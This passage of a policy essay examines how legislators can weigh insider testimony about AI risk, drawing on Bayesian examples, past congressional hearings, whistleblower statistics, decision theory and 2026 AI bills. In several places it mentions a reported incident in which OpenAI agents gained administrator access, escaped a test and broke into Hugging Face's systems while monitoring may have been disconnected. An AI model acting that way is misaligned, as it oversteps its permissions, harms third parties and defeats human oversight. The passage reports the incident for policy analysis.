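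Some of the resistance to outside audits may be negotiable. In May 2026, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it supported a bill requiring outside safety audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). A bipartisan group of six U.S. House members has proposed that auditors accredited by the Commerce Department examine the security of the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. If the law required the audit and someone other than the developer chose the auditor, the auditor would have less reason to fear losing access.

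### When refusing a check is itself evidence

A company's refusal to let anyone check a claim can be evidence that the claim is false, for the same reason that silence is revealing when a company could publish a good result. How strong that evidence is depends on how often companies with nothing to hide would also refuse.

Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious incident, and that a company hiding one would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If innocent companies also refuse 60% of the time, because their lawyers object to most inspections, a refusal should raise her estimate only to 27%. Now suppose the committee asks only that two cleared staff read one log at the company's office. If innocent companies would refuse that 10% of the time, and companies hiding an incident would still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal should raise her estimate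 to 69%. The committee therefore learns more from a refusal if it first narrows the request so that innocent companies have little reason to refuse.

By this standard, legislators can learn very little from Altman's absence from the hearing. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday before a Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Chief executives with nothing to hide often decline invitations like that. Legislators could have learned more if he had refused a choice of several dates, or if the company had refused to send the head of its investigation in his place.

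OpenAI's failure to say whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests is more suspicious. It could answer yes or no without giving away a trade secret. Still, a lawyer expecting a lawsuit might advise a client not to answer even if the truth were harmless.

Partial consent is harder to interpret. OpenAI said the period it let METR study began on the day a model first gained administrator access to a key system and ended on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside its scope. These limits are sensible for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but they don't explain why OpenAI offered no similar study of the periods before and after. A legislator can therefore reasonably be more doubtful about those periods than about the one METR saw.

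Legislators should be particularly careful about what they infer from lost records. In American civil cases, Rule 37(e) lets a court presume that missing electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. Resets that wiped parts of METR's transcripts during the tests don't meet that standard. In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had used disappearing messages, and that they reject its account of why they lost their jobs. Without more evidence, their use of those messages doesn't meet the standard either.

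A refusal alone also doesn't reveal what the refuser is protecting. For years Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and many governments concluded that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles. He later told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to know how weak Iraq was. An AI company that refuses to open its logs could similarly be hiding a second break-in, a valuable training method or an embarrassingly careless security team.

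## How often insiders have been right before

When a committee can't check a claim, it can still ask what share of similar claims have turned out to be true, which statisticians call the *base rate*. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 40 of the witness's 230 warnings were true, so the base rate for his warnings was about 17%. A member who knew that figure could use it as her starting estimate before hearing any details. She should not raise the estimate because he has given a warning, since the 17% was calculated only from cases in which he gave one.

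Nobody knows how often insiders in general have been right, and famous cases are a poor guide. Suppose insiders give legislatures 100 serious warnings, of which 20 are true. After a disaster, people look up who predicted it, so 15 of the true warnings become famous, compared with only four of the 80 false ones. A legislator who studied only the famous cases would find that 15 out of 19, or about 79%, were right, even though only 20% of all the warnings were.

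People remember insiders' reassurances, unlike their warnings, mostly when they prove wrong, because an executive who correctly says that his plant is safe attracts little attention. A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years fixing date errors before 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, some people concluded that there had never been a problem.

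The six hearings below are all famous, so counting how often insiders were right in them can't produce a base rate. They are still worth studying because, for most of them, people have had decades to compare the testimony with what happened.

### Three nuclear engineers, 1976

In February 1976, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. They were well placed to judge reactor safety. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor was responsible for designing many safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation. Minor's resignation letter called nuclear reactors and weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

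On 18 February the engineers were due to testify before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, together with a specialist who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chairman, Senator John Pastore, had invited them, although Nader described him in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* as the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades. The engineers testified that so many defects in design, construction and operation had accumulated that an accident was certain, and only the time and place were unknown. Bridenbaugh also had a much narrower concern about the Mark I, a containment structure that General Electric had sold for many of its reactors. He thought it might not withstand the forces released when a pipe broke and steam rushed into the pool of water meant to condense it.

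According to TIME, General Electric replied that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced that reactors could operate safely. It also denied that the three engineers had raised their doubts with management, though they said they had. Nobody seems to have questioned their sincerity, but the timing looked political because Californians were about to vote on a measure to restrict nuclear power, and the engineers campaigned for it.

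Regulators let the plants keep running while their owners studied the Mark I, and the owners later strengthened it. California's legislature passed milder limits on new plants a few days before voters rejected the ballot measure by about two to one.

Three years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. The confusing control room was the kind of problem Hubbard and Minor knew about, but another company had built the reactor, and its containment held. In 2011, three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima in Japan and released a great deal of radiation. That accident does not clearly vindicate Bridenbaugh, because it was caused by a tsunami that cut off the plant's power, and he told reporters that the flaw he had resigned over had probably been fixed there.

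The narrow claim about the Mark I was right, as the industry's own repairs confirm. The forecast of an accident also came true, but it had no date, and an accident was fairly likely with hundreds of reactors running for decades. Nothing that has happened at a reactor since supports Minor's claim about all life on the planet, which had the least to do with his job.

### Recombinant DNA, 1977

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist phoned to object that the work could put a tumour virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg came to share the concern, and scientists voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA research at his urging in 1974, according to Distillations.

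The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume experiments under safety rules, with only four or five voting against. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that they had no infection or accident to learn from, and that the experiments they considered too dangerous to allow were the ones that could have shown whether there was any danger.

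In 1977, a House subcommittee heard testimony about recombinant DNA research on 12 days between March and September (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977, title page). Senator Edward Kennedy was also promoting a bill on the subject. The existing rules applied only to federally funded laboratories, but in *Doomsday*, TIME expected a federal law to extend restrictions to industry.

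But many of the scientists who had raised the alarm were changing their minds. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that Roy Curtiss, who helped originate the rules, wrote to the director of the National Institutes of Health in April with evidence for loosening them. In June, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. TIME's *Not so dangerous after all?* found that most experts now thought they had greatly overstated the dangers. Congress never passed a law, and the rules stayed largely intact until the end of 1978.

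A suspicious legislator could have found a selfish reason for this reversal. The scientists had learned that Congress might regulate them, and there was money to be made from the technique. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* noted that General Electric already held three patents and that Stanford and the University of California had applied for others.

But the scientists also had new evidence. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that a bit of foreign DNA could not make the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium dangerous. Government researchers later put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacterium and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health during the dispute, wrote that none of the feared hazards had appeared in about 15 years. Scientists used the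 technique far more in that time and under looser rules, so the original precautions probably don't explain the absence of harm.

Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge the Asilomar scientists by what happened later. He is right if we are judging whether they behaved sensibly, because they said only that a disaster was possible and that they didn't know how likely it was. But to calculate a base rate, we have to count outcomes and decide whether "this might be dangerous, and we should find out" is a false warning when the danger turns out to be small. I would say it accurately described what scientists knew in 1974 but poorly predicted what the experiments would do.

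### Tobacco executives, 1994

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and each said he believed it was not.

Legislators already had public grounds to doubt the seven tobacco executives who denied that nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that it was, and all seven men ran companies that depended on selling it. Two weeks after the executives testified, the subcommittee heard from Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, who had studied nicotine at Philip Morris in the early 1980s. They said their rats had repeatedly pressed a lever to give themselves the drug. The company had stopped them from publishing the work and then closed the laboratory.

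Internal documents soon supported the two scientists. A paralegal at a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, had copied thousands of pages, and the press began to report their contents in May. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but never charged them. Each had testified about his own belief, which a memo written by someone else 31 years earlier could not prove. The memo was very good evidence of what the company had known, though. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the main cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades, including about addiction.

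Congress was slow to act. The subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, lost his post when Republicans won the House that November, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

The executives had better access to information than anyone else in the room, but their testimony was false. An estimate of how often insiders are right has to include testimony like theirs as well as whistleblowers' warnings.

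### The L0pht hackers, 1998

In May 1998, seven hackers told a Senate committee that they could shut down the internet. They belonged to L0pht, a Boston group that looked for flaws in other people's software, and they testified under names like Mudge and Space Rogue. They weren't insiders, because they didn't work for the companies they criticised, but the senators had the same difficulty judging their claims as they would with insiders.

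Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, asked whether the group's seven members could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge replied that any one of them could, by separating the big carriers from one another. He added that they had already told several government agencies, according to the transcript, *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998). CBS News reported that security experts thought the group's claims might be hyperbole.

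The weakness was real, because each carrier decides where to send data by trusting what neighbouring carriers tell it, and no secure, automatic system checked that information. According to *How an unfixed Net glitch could strand you offline* (Svensson, 2010), the same weakness had already caused an outage in April 1997, when an employee of a small internet provider misprogrammed a router and millions of people in North America lost access for about an hour. The committee's staff could have found out about the 1997 outage before the hearing.

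Nobody has ever carried out the attack Mudge described, so his estimate of 30 minutes is untested. Mudge, whose real name is Peiter Zatko, later said it would probably take a few hours, partly because an attacker would have to hit more carriers than in 1998.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified alongside L0pht, predicted that many satellite navigation receivers would fail around 21 August 1999, when a counter in the system ran out of digits and reset. The counter did reset that night, and some older units failed, including car navigation systems in Japan, but there was no serious disruption.

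Government auditors had also given the committee reports on weak computer security at the State Department and in air traffic control. These reports were better evidence about the government's computers than anything L0pht claimed, because the auditors had examined the systems from the inside.

L0pht's members funded most of their own work, but they took consulting jobs when money ran short and later joined a security start-up, so they stood to gain from alarming senators. They also wanted software companies to be liable for flaws.

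The senators took the L0pht hackers seriously and promised to act, but The Washington Post (2015) called what followed "a tragedy of missed opportunity". In 2003 the Bush administration declared it vital to repair the routing system. By 2010 carriers had done very little, and the government had no direct power to make them do more. The National Security Archive (2019) concluded that several other problems from the hearing were still unresolved 20 years later, including insecure power and transport systems. It also described Thompson as prescient for asking about foreign governments hiring groups like L0pht.

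### Frances Haugen, 2021

Frances Haugen left Facebook in May 2021, after about two years as a product manager, with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and Congress, and filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 5 October she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook's own research showed its products harmed children and spread anger, and that the company had chosen profit over fixing them.

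The best-known document was a slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns. It reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook did not claim the slide was fake, but objected that she had misrepresented the research. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems in that survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

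The company also questioned how much she could know, saying that she had never attended a meeting where top executives made a decision and had repeatedly told the senators she did not work on the subjects they were asking about. This was a reasonable objection to her account of why executives acted as they did, but it did not affect her account of the documents, which anyone could read.

Facebook's researchers had clearly found some of these problems and told colleagues about them. The amount of harm Instagram causes is less certain, because a girl's belief that an app made her feel worse is only modest evidence that it did, and scientists still disagree about social media's effects on teenagers. I know of no public action by the SEC on Haugen's complaints. The possibility of an SEC award would have given her a financial interest in being believed.

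Her testimony helped produce the Kids Online Safety Act, which two members of the subcommittee introduced four months later. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse at the end of that year.

### David Grusch, 2023

Senators could read Haugen's documents, but David Grusch asked members of the House to rely on accounts from people they had never met. Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, had worked with a Pentagon task force on unidentified aerial phenomena, then the official term for UFOs. On 26 July 2023, he testified under oath that the US government had run a secret programme for decades to recover crashed craft and work out how they were built. He also said it had recovered "non-human" biological material.

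He had not seen any craft himself. He said he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years, some of whom had shown him photographs and documents. He would not give details in public because they were classified, but said he had given names and locations to the inspector general who oversees the intelligence agencies. He therefore had good access to people who believed in the programme but not to the programme itself.

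Having forty witnesses means little if they heard the story from one another. In March 2024, the Pentagon office that investigates UFO reports published a history of the government's work on them. The office found no evidence that the United States had ever recovered alien technology, and attributed most of the claims to a small group of people who repeated the same stories. It also said that some witnesses had misidentified real secret programmes that had nothing to do with aliens.

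The Pentagon was investigating an accusation against itself, so its report can't settle whether Grusch's claim is true. But the claim was very unlikely to begin with, and it remains unconfirmed because nobody has produced an object that an outside laboratory could test.

In response, two senators proposed a board that could declassify records about the phenomena, but negotiators removed it from the final law. The law instead ordered the National Archives to collect the records and provided for their eventual release.

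### What the six cases have in common

| Hearing | Access | Interest | Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric engineers, 1976 | Direct, in safety and control systems | Gave up their jobs; campaigned against nuclear power | The industry had its own studies of the containment | Containment flaw confirmed; wider danger disputed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1977 | Direct, but the hazard was hypothetical | Warnings restricted their own work; reassurance protected it | Published science | Feared hazard largely overstated |
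| Tobacco executives, 1994 | Direct, including company research | Very strong | Leaked after they testified, and contradicted them | False |
| L0pht, 1998 | Outsiders who had tested software | Some consulting work; reputation | Audits of other systems | Weakness confirmed; 30 minutes never tested |
| Haugen, 2021 | Direct for some work, documents for the rest | Possible SEC award | Tens of thousands of pages | Documents genuine; size of harm disputed |
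| Grusch, 2023 | Mostly second-hand | Reputation; a dispute with his former employers | None public | Unconfirmed |

In these cases, internal records mattered more than the witness's rank. The tobacco executives were the most senior witnesses and the most clearly wrong. Haugen was fairly junior, but people could check the records she had copied.

Narrow claims also held up better than sweeping ones. Bridenbaugh was right about a containment structure and Mudge about routing, but their accompanying larger claims of disaster are still in dispute or have not come true. This is partly because narrow claims are easier to confirm, but it is another reason to judge each of a witness's claims separately.

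### What the statistics on whistleblowers measure

Researchers and regulators have counted thousands of reports from insiders in other fields. Three of their figures could be mistaken for a base rate.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed small companies, foreign companies and weak cases, which left 216. After reading about 800 news articles per case, they concluded that employees had brought 17% of the frauds to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

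Employees exposed 17% of the study's 216 cases of apparent fraud, or about 37, so they are an important source of information about fraud. But we can't infer from this how often employees are right, because the study began with cases of apparent fraud and worked backwards to whoever had exposed them. The figure would be 17% whether employees had made 40 accusations in total, nearly all of them right, or 4,000, with fewer than 1% right.

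The denominator also leaves out undiscovered frauds. The same three economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. No court found fraud in any of the 216 cases, because they settled before a verdict.

Dyck and colleagues also found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. An earlier version of their paper found that these rewards had not increased frivolous lawsuits. That is some evidence that rewarding whistleblowers doesn't have to make their claims less accurate.

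Few tips to the SEC's whistleblower programme lead to awards. ThinkAdvisor's *The SEC's Whistleblower Bounty Program Needs Reform* (2019) counted 70 awards from about 33,000 tips, or roughly 0.2%. In the 2025 financial year, the SEC received about 27,000 tips and made awards to 48 people, again about 0.2%.

The 99.8% figure does not measure the share of tips that are false, because a tipster gets an award only if the tip was original and led to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. A true report of a smaller fraud earns nothing, and neither does a true report that investigators never used. Cases take years, so most of the people who received awards in 2025 had sent their tips much earlier.

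The number of tips is also misleading. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's tips to two people. Excluding those tips raises the rate from 0.18% to 0.32%. Many of the other tips came from investors or strangers, who are less well placed than employees to know about a fraud. A better measure would be the share of employees' tips that investigators thought worth pursuing, but the law review article *Going Darker* notes that the SEC has never disclosed how often the office that sorts tips refers them for further investigation.

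The figures for reports made inside companies look much more favourable. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms, has found in recent years that its typical client substantiates about 45% of the reports it investigates. Reports from people who give their names are substantiated more often than anonymous ones, perhaps because investigators can question the person who reported.

But in nearly all these cases, the employer decided whether a complaint about its own staff was true. An employer may be too lenient with a senior manager, and "unsubstantiated" can mean investigators found too little evidence either way. About half the reports concern matters such as harassment, discrimination or a rude supervisor, on which an ordinary employee is usually a good witness. A company that substantiates 45% of those might substantiate far more or far fewer reports that an AI model is dangerous.

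A member who starts from the wrong one of these figures could make a very large error. If an engineer supports a claim with an internal email that is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, a member who started at 45% should now be 94% confident in the claim, while one who started at 0.2% should be only 4% confident. I don't think either figure is a sensible starting point for testimony about AI, and a member who has nothing better should try several and see whether the conclusion changes.

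A legislature could produce a better figure itself. Staff could list every checkable claim that insiders make at its AI hearings in one year, including the reassuring ones, and write down at the time what would count as true. Two years later, they could check the results. This would take one or two people a few weeks, and because staff would list the claims before anyone knew the outcomes, the sample would not favor predictions that later became famous.

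### What California took from tobacco and energy

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known official attempt to apply such history to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. It compares AI with several earlier industries, and two of its main examples are tobacco and energy.

In both industries, the companies' own researchers knew more than executives admitted. Tobacco companies had confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for campaigns that cast doubt on it, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". When Congress first required a warning on cigarette packets in the 1960s, the companies successfully lobbied for a single mild line. In 1998, the four largest companies signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of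 $200–240 billion over 25 years, according to the report.

The energy case is less familiar. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. According to Bommasani and colleagues, scientists at ExxonMobil later predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980, the Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

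Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should "trust but verify". They want lawmakers to use what AI companies know, but also to require more disclosure, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test the companies' claims. The two cases support this fairly well, because the internal research was mostly right, the public statements were misleading, and a legislator who had seen the research would have needed much less testimony.

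The cases are much weaker evidence of how often companies mislead legislators. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to find lessons but can't show how common such deception is. Somebody could fill a second report with companies that correctly said their products were safe. They do include happier examples, such as seat belts and building codes, and they say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

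Some people who commented on a draft thought the comparison with tobacco companies was unfair because AI companies publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and set out in advance how they will respond to danger. One could add that tobacco executives denied the harm, whereas many leaders of AI companies say publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. A company copying the tobacco strategy would be unlikely to give such warnings.

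This is a good objection to the idea that AI companies are hiding the danger in general, but a weaker one to the idea that they might hide a particular failure. Admitting that a catastrophe is possible in the future usually harms a company less than admitting that its monitoring failed last month. OpenAI's leaders had talked about catastrophic risk for years, but the company's August 2026 reply to Congress did not mention the two employees who had warned about its monitoring.

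Recombinant DNA may be a better comparison than tobacco because, as with AI, the people doing the work raised the alarm. Most of them later decided they had been too worried, and they seem to have been right, so AI developers may reach the same conclusion. But the biologists stopped the experiments they feared until they had agreed on rules, and then tested whether the danger was real. AI companies have mostly kept building while they investigate. Biologists also never saw the accidents they imagined, whereas AI agents have already escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems.

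## How strong testimony must be before a legislature acts

In 1974, biologists halted some of their own DNA research because they thought it might cause an epidemic. They did not expect one, but they thought a delay was worth accepting until they knew more. People often act against dangers they consider unlikely, as when they insure a house against fire. So the anonymous lawmaker who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong about human extinction could consistently have voted for some of the bills that other members were promoting that week.

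### When a measure is worth its cost

Decision theory offers a simple rule. A legislature should adopt a measure if

probability of harm × loss the measure would avert > cost of the measure

The public pays for a measure whether or not the danger is real, but benefits only if it is. The measure is worth adopting if the probability of harm is at least the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert.

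Suppose an unreleased model might be able to shut down a power grid, which would do $10 billion of damage, and a committee is considering two measures:

- A duty to report security incidents quickly would cost $200 million and prevent a fifth of the damage ($2 billion). It is worth adopting if the probability of harm is above 10%.
- Keeping such models off the market for a year would cost $4 billion and prevent four fifths of the damage ($8 billion). It is worth adopting only above 50%.

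A member who starts at 5% should reject both the reporting duty and the delay. The warning from the engineer in the earlier example raises her estimate to 17%, which is high enough to support the reporting duty but far too low to support the delay. A second independent engineer raises it to 46%, still just short of what the delay requires, and a third raises it to 77%, which is enough. If the second and third engineers are only repeating the first, she should support only the reporting duty.

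These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, but the rule can still show when a dispute about a witness doesn't affect the decision. If the reporting duty cost only $50 million, it would be worth adopting at any probability above 2.5%, so even a member who ignored the engineer and kept their estimate at 5% should vote for it.

The engineer's inside knowledge mainly helps the committee estimate the probability. She may know little about how much a year's delay would hurt hospitals or small businesses, or whether a government office could enforce it, so the committee needs other witnesses on those questions. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so members may reasonably reject a measure that satisfies it if most of the losses fall on people who gain nothing from AI.

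### Who decides that the evidence is enough

In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the same problem. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. Henschen explains in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that the argument takes its name from "inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

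When a company's scientist testifies that a model is safe, he has decided that the remaining chance of disaster is low enough. A former colleague who has seen the same results may refuse to call the model safe because she considers a mistake more serious than he does. The two may agree on every fact about the model even though their testimony seems to conflict.

The obvious objection is that this lets people's values determine what they accept as fact. A scientist who dreads regulation could demand overwhelming proof of danger, an activist could demand almost none, and both could claim to be scientific. Jeffrey (1956) thought scientists could avoid this by reporting the probability of a hypothesis instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leaving the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and that a mistake would do more harm in some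 than in others. For example, evidence that a model can't attack a power grid might be good enough to let ten researchers use it but not to release it to the public.

Rudner had already considered this proposal and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that it is 5%. This is not very convincing, since someone can give a best estimate without treating it as settled. Heather Douglas gave a more practical reply in a 2000 paper, which described how three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers to see whether dioxin caused cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Each group had to decide how to classify borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability. Someone who reads a thousand transcripts of an AI system's reasoning has to make similar decisions about which ones show deception.

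Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, answers the objection by arguing that values can help a scientist decide whether she has enough evidence, but can't take the place of evidence. For example, she may ask for another test because a mistake would kill people, but she may not count fewer tumours because she wants the chemical to stay on sale. *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* (2022) also argues that one can tell legitimate value influences from illegitimate ones by asking whether they get in the way of reaching the truth.

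A committee can follow most of Jeffrey's advice and still allow for Douglas's point. It can ask an evaluator for a probability, and for the results under both a strict and a loose definition of deception. If 12 transcripts count as deceptive under the strict definition and 90 under the loose one, members can see how much the result depends on the definition. They can then decide in public how much risk to accept, and voters can remove them if they decide badly.

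The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI, would delegate that decision. It defines acceptable protection against catastrophe as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Private verification organisations would assess whether the largest developers meet that standard. Those organisations may be good at estimating the risk, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many deaths a faster cure for cancer would justify.

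### A scale of measures

A measure that would do little harm if the warning turned out to be false needs less evidence behind it. That gives a rough order:

| Measure | Cost if the warning is false | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | An hour of staff time | Almost any claim that would matter if true |
| Compelled documents | Legal fees; some risk to secrets | A specific claim from someone in a position to know |
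| Reporting duties | Paperwork; some embarrassment | Signs that serious incidents happen and can stay hidden |
| Whistleblower protection | Some mistaken or malicious reports | Signs that staff have reason to keep quiet |
| Outside testing | Staff, secrets and perhaps weeks of delay | A modest chance of serious harm that tests could detect |
| Licensing | Blocked or late products; less competition | Independent evidence of danger, and tests good enough to base a refusal on |
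| A general pause | Most of what AI would have added in that time | Strong independent evidence, and reason to think milder measures would fail |

The order depends on the details, since pausing one model for a week could cost less than a badly written reporting rule.

Legislators can justify the first few measures without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. Liu reports that at the September 2026 Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents with AI agents may never become public. That concern is enough to support a reporting duty, and California, New York and Illinois have already enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Senate proposal would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure nationally (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026).

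Outside testing puts a heavier burden on developers. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in one bipartisan bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited this kind of burden by requiring continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

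#### The three bills of December 2026

By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in front of it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far up the scale they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, as Representative Lori Trahan revised it, relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Most of it sits at the level of reporting and outside testing.
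- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing law. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes close to a pause.

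Testimony that justifies one part of a bill may not justify the rest. The evidence that OpenAI missed warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face is a good reason to put evaluators inside companies. It is a much weaker reason to cap the growth of capabilities, because better monitoring might have prevented the break-in.

Licensing also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify an emergency order against a model, so a lack of evidence would favour the developer. Under MONITOR, a developer has to win approval, so a lack of evidence could keep the model off the market. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline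 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That requirement is reasonable if developers can realistically meet it. If no test can show that a model is safe, a licensing law could become a ban that Congress did not vote for.

A legislature can also create a strong power on fairly weak evidence and require better evidence before anyone uses it. For example, under FRONTIER's July version, the Secretary could restrict a model on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but only for 45 days. A longer, 90-day order required a written finding, and extending it required a new finding. The summary gives no probability for "imminent", so courts might have had to decide how sure the Secretary must be.

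Schiff wrote in September that experts and executives were warning of serious threats and that "we must heed their call". But he had been hearing about the threat to humanity "for years" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), so the warnings can't have been the main new development. He also cited developers losing control of AI agents, which is better evidence for new rules than the warnings are. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Whether the case for licensing is strong enough depends partly on what would happen without it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. If so, it would add less burden and less protection than it appears to.

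A law also prevents less harm if nobody can carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release would be effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had enough staff to keep up.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders promised after Coxon's resignation is at the top of the scale. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Evidence that nobody can build such a system safely today would support a temporary ban. To justify a permanent one, Congress would also need reason to think that nobody will ever be able to, which no insider can know.

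### Paying for better evidence

Some measures are worth taking mainly because of what legislators learn from them. Economists call this benefit the *value of information*, and it can be calculated the same way as the value of any other measure.

The member who reached 17%, and so decided against a year's delay, might decide differently if she could first order a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 such decisions, about 174 of the models would be dangerous. The test would flag 139 of those and 41 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 77% chance of being dangerous, and she should delay it. Delaying all 180 flagged models would cost about $720 billion and avert $1,110 billion of damage. The net gain is about $390 million per decision, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the test.

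Information is useful for a decision only if some possible answer would change that decision. Hearing from another engineer like the first would not help her make this one, because even a second warning would leave her estimate at 46%.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend what they call evidence-generating policy for this reason. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a good example. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves, and let federal evaluators ask developers how much of that work no human reviews. Congress could then compare Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of fully automated AI research with those figures. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) calls for developers to preserve logs as part of mandatory incident reporting. Carson runs an advocacy group that wants more regulation, but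 a member of Congress who thinks the danger is exaggerated should want the logs too, since they might show that she is right.

Asking for more evidence can also delay a decision indefinitely. Tobacco companies paid for research for decades partly because it let them say the question was still open. A committee can guard against this by writing down, before it orders a study, which result would change its mind and when it will vote.

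### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

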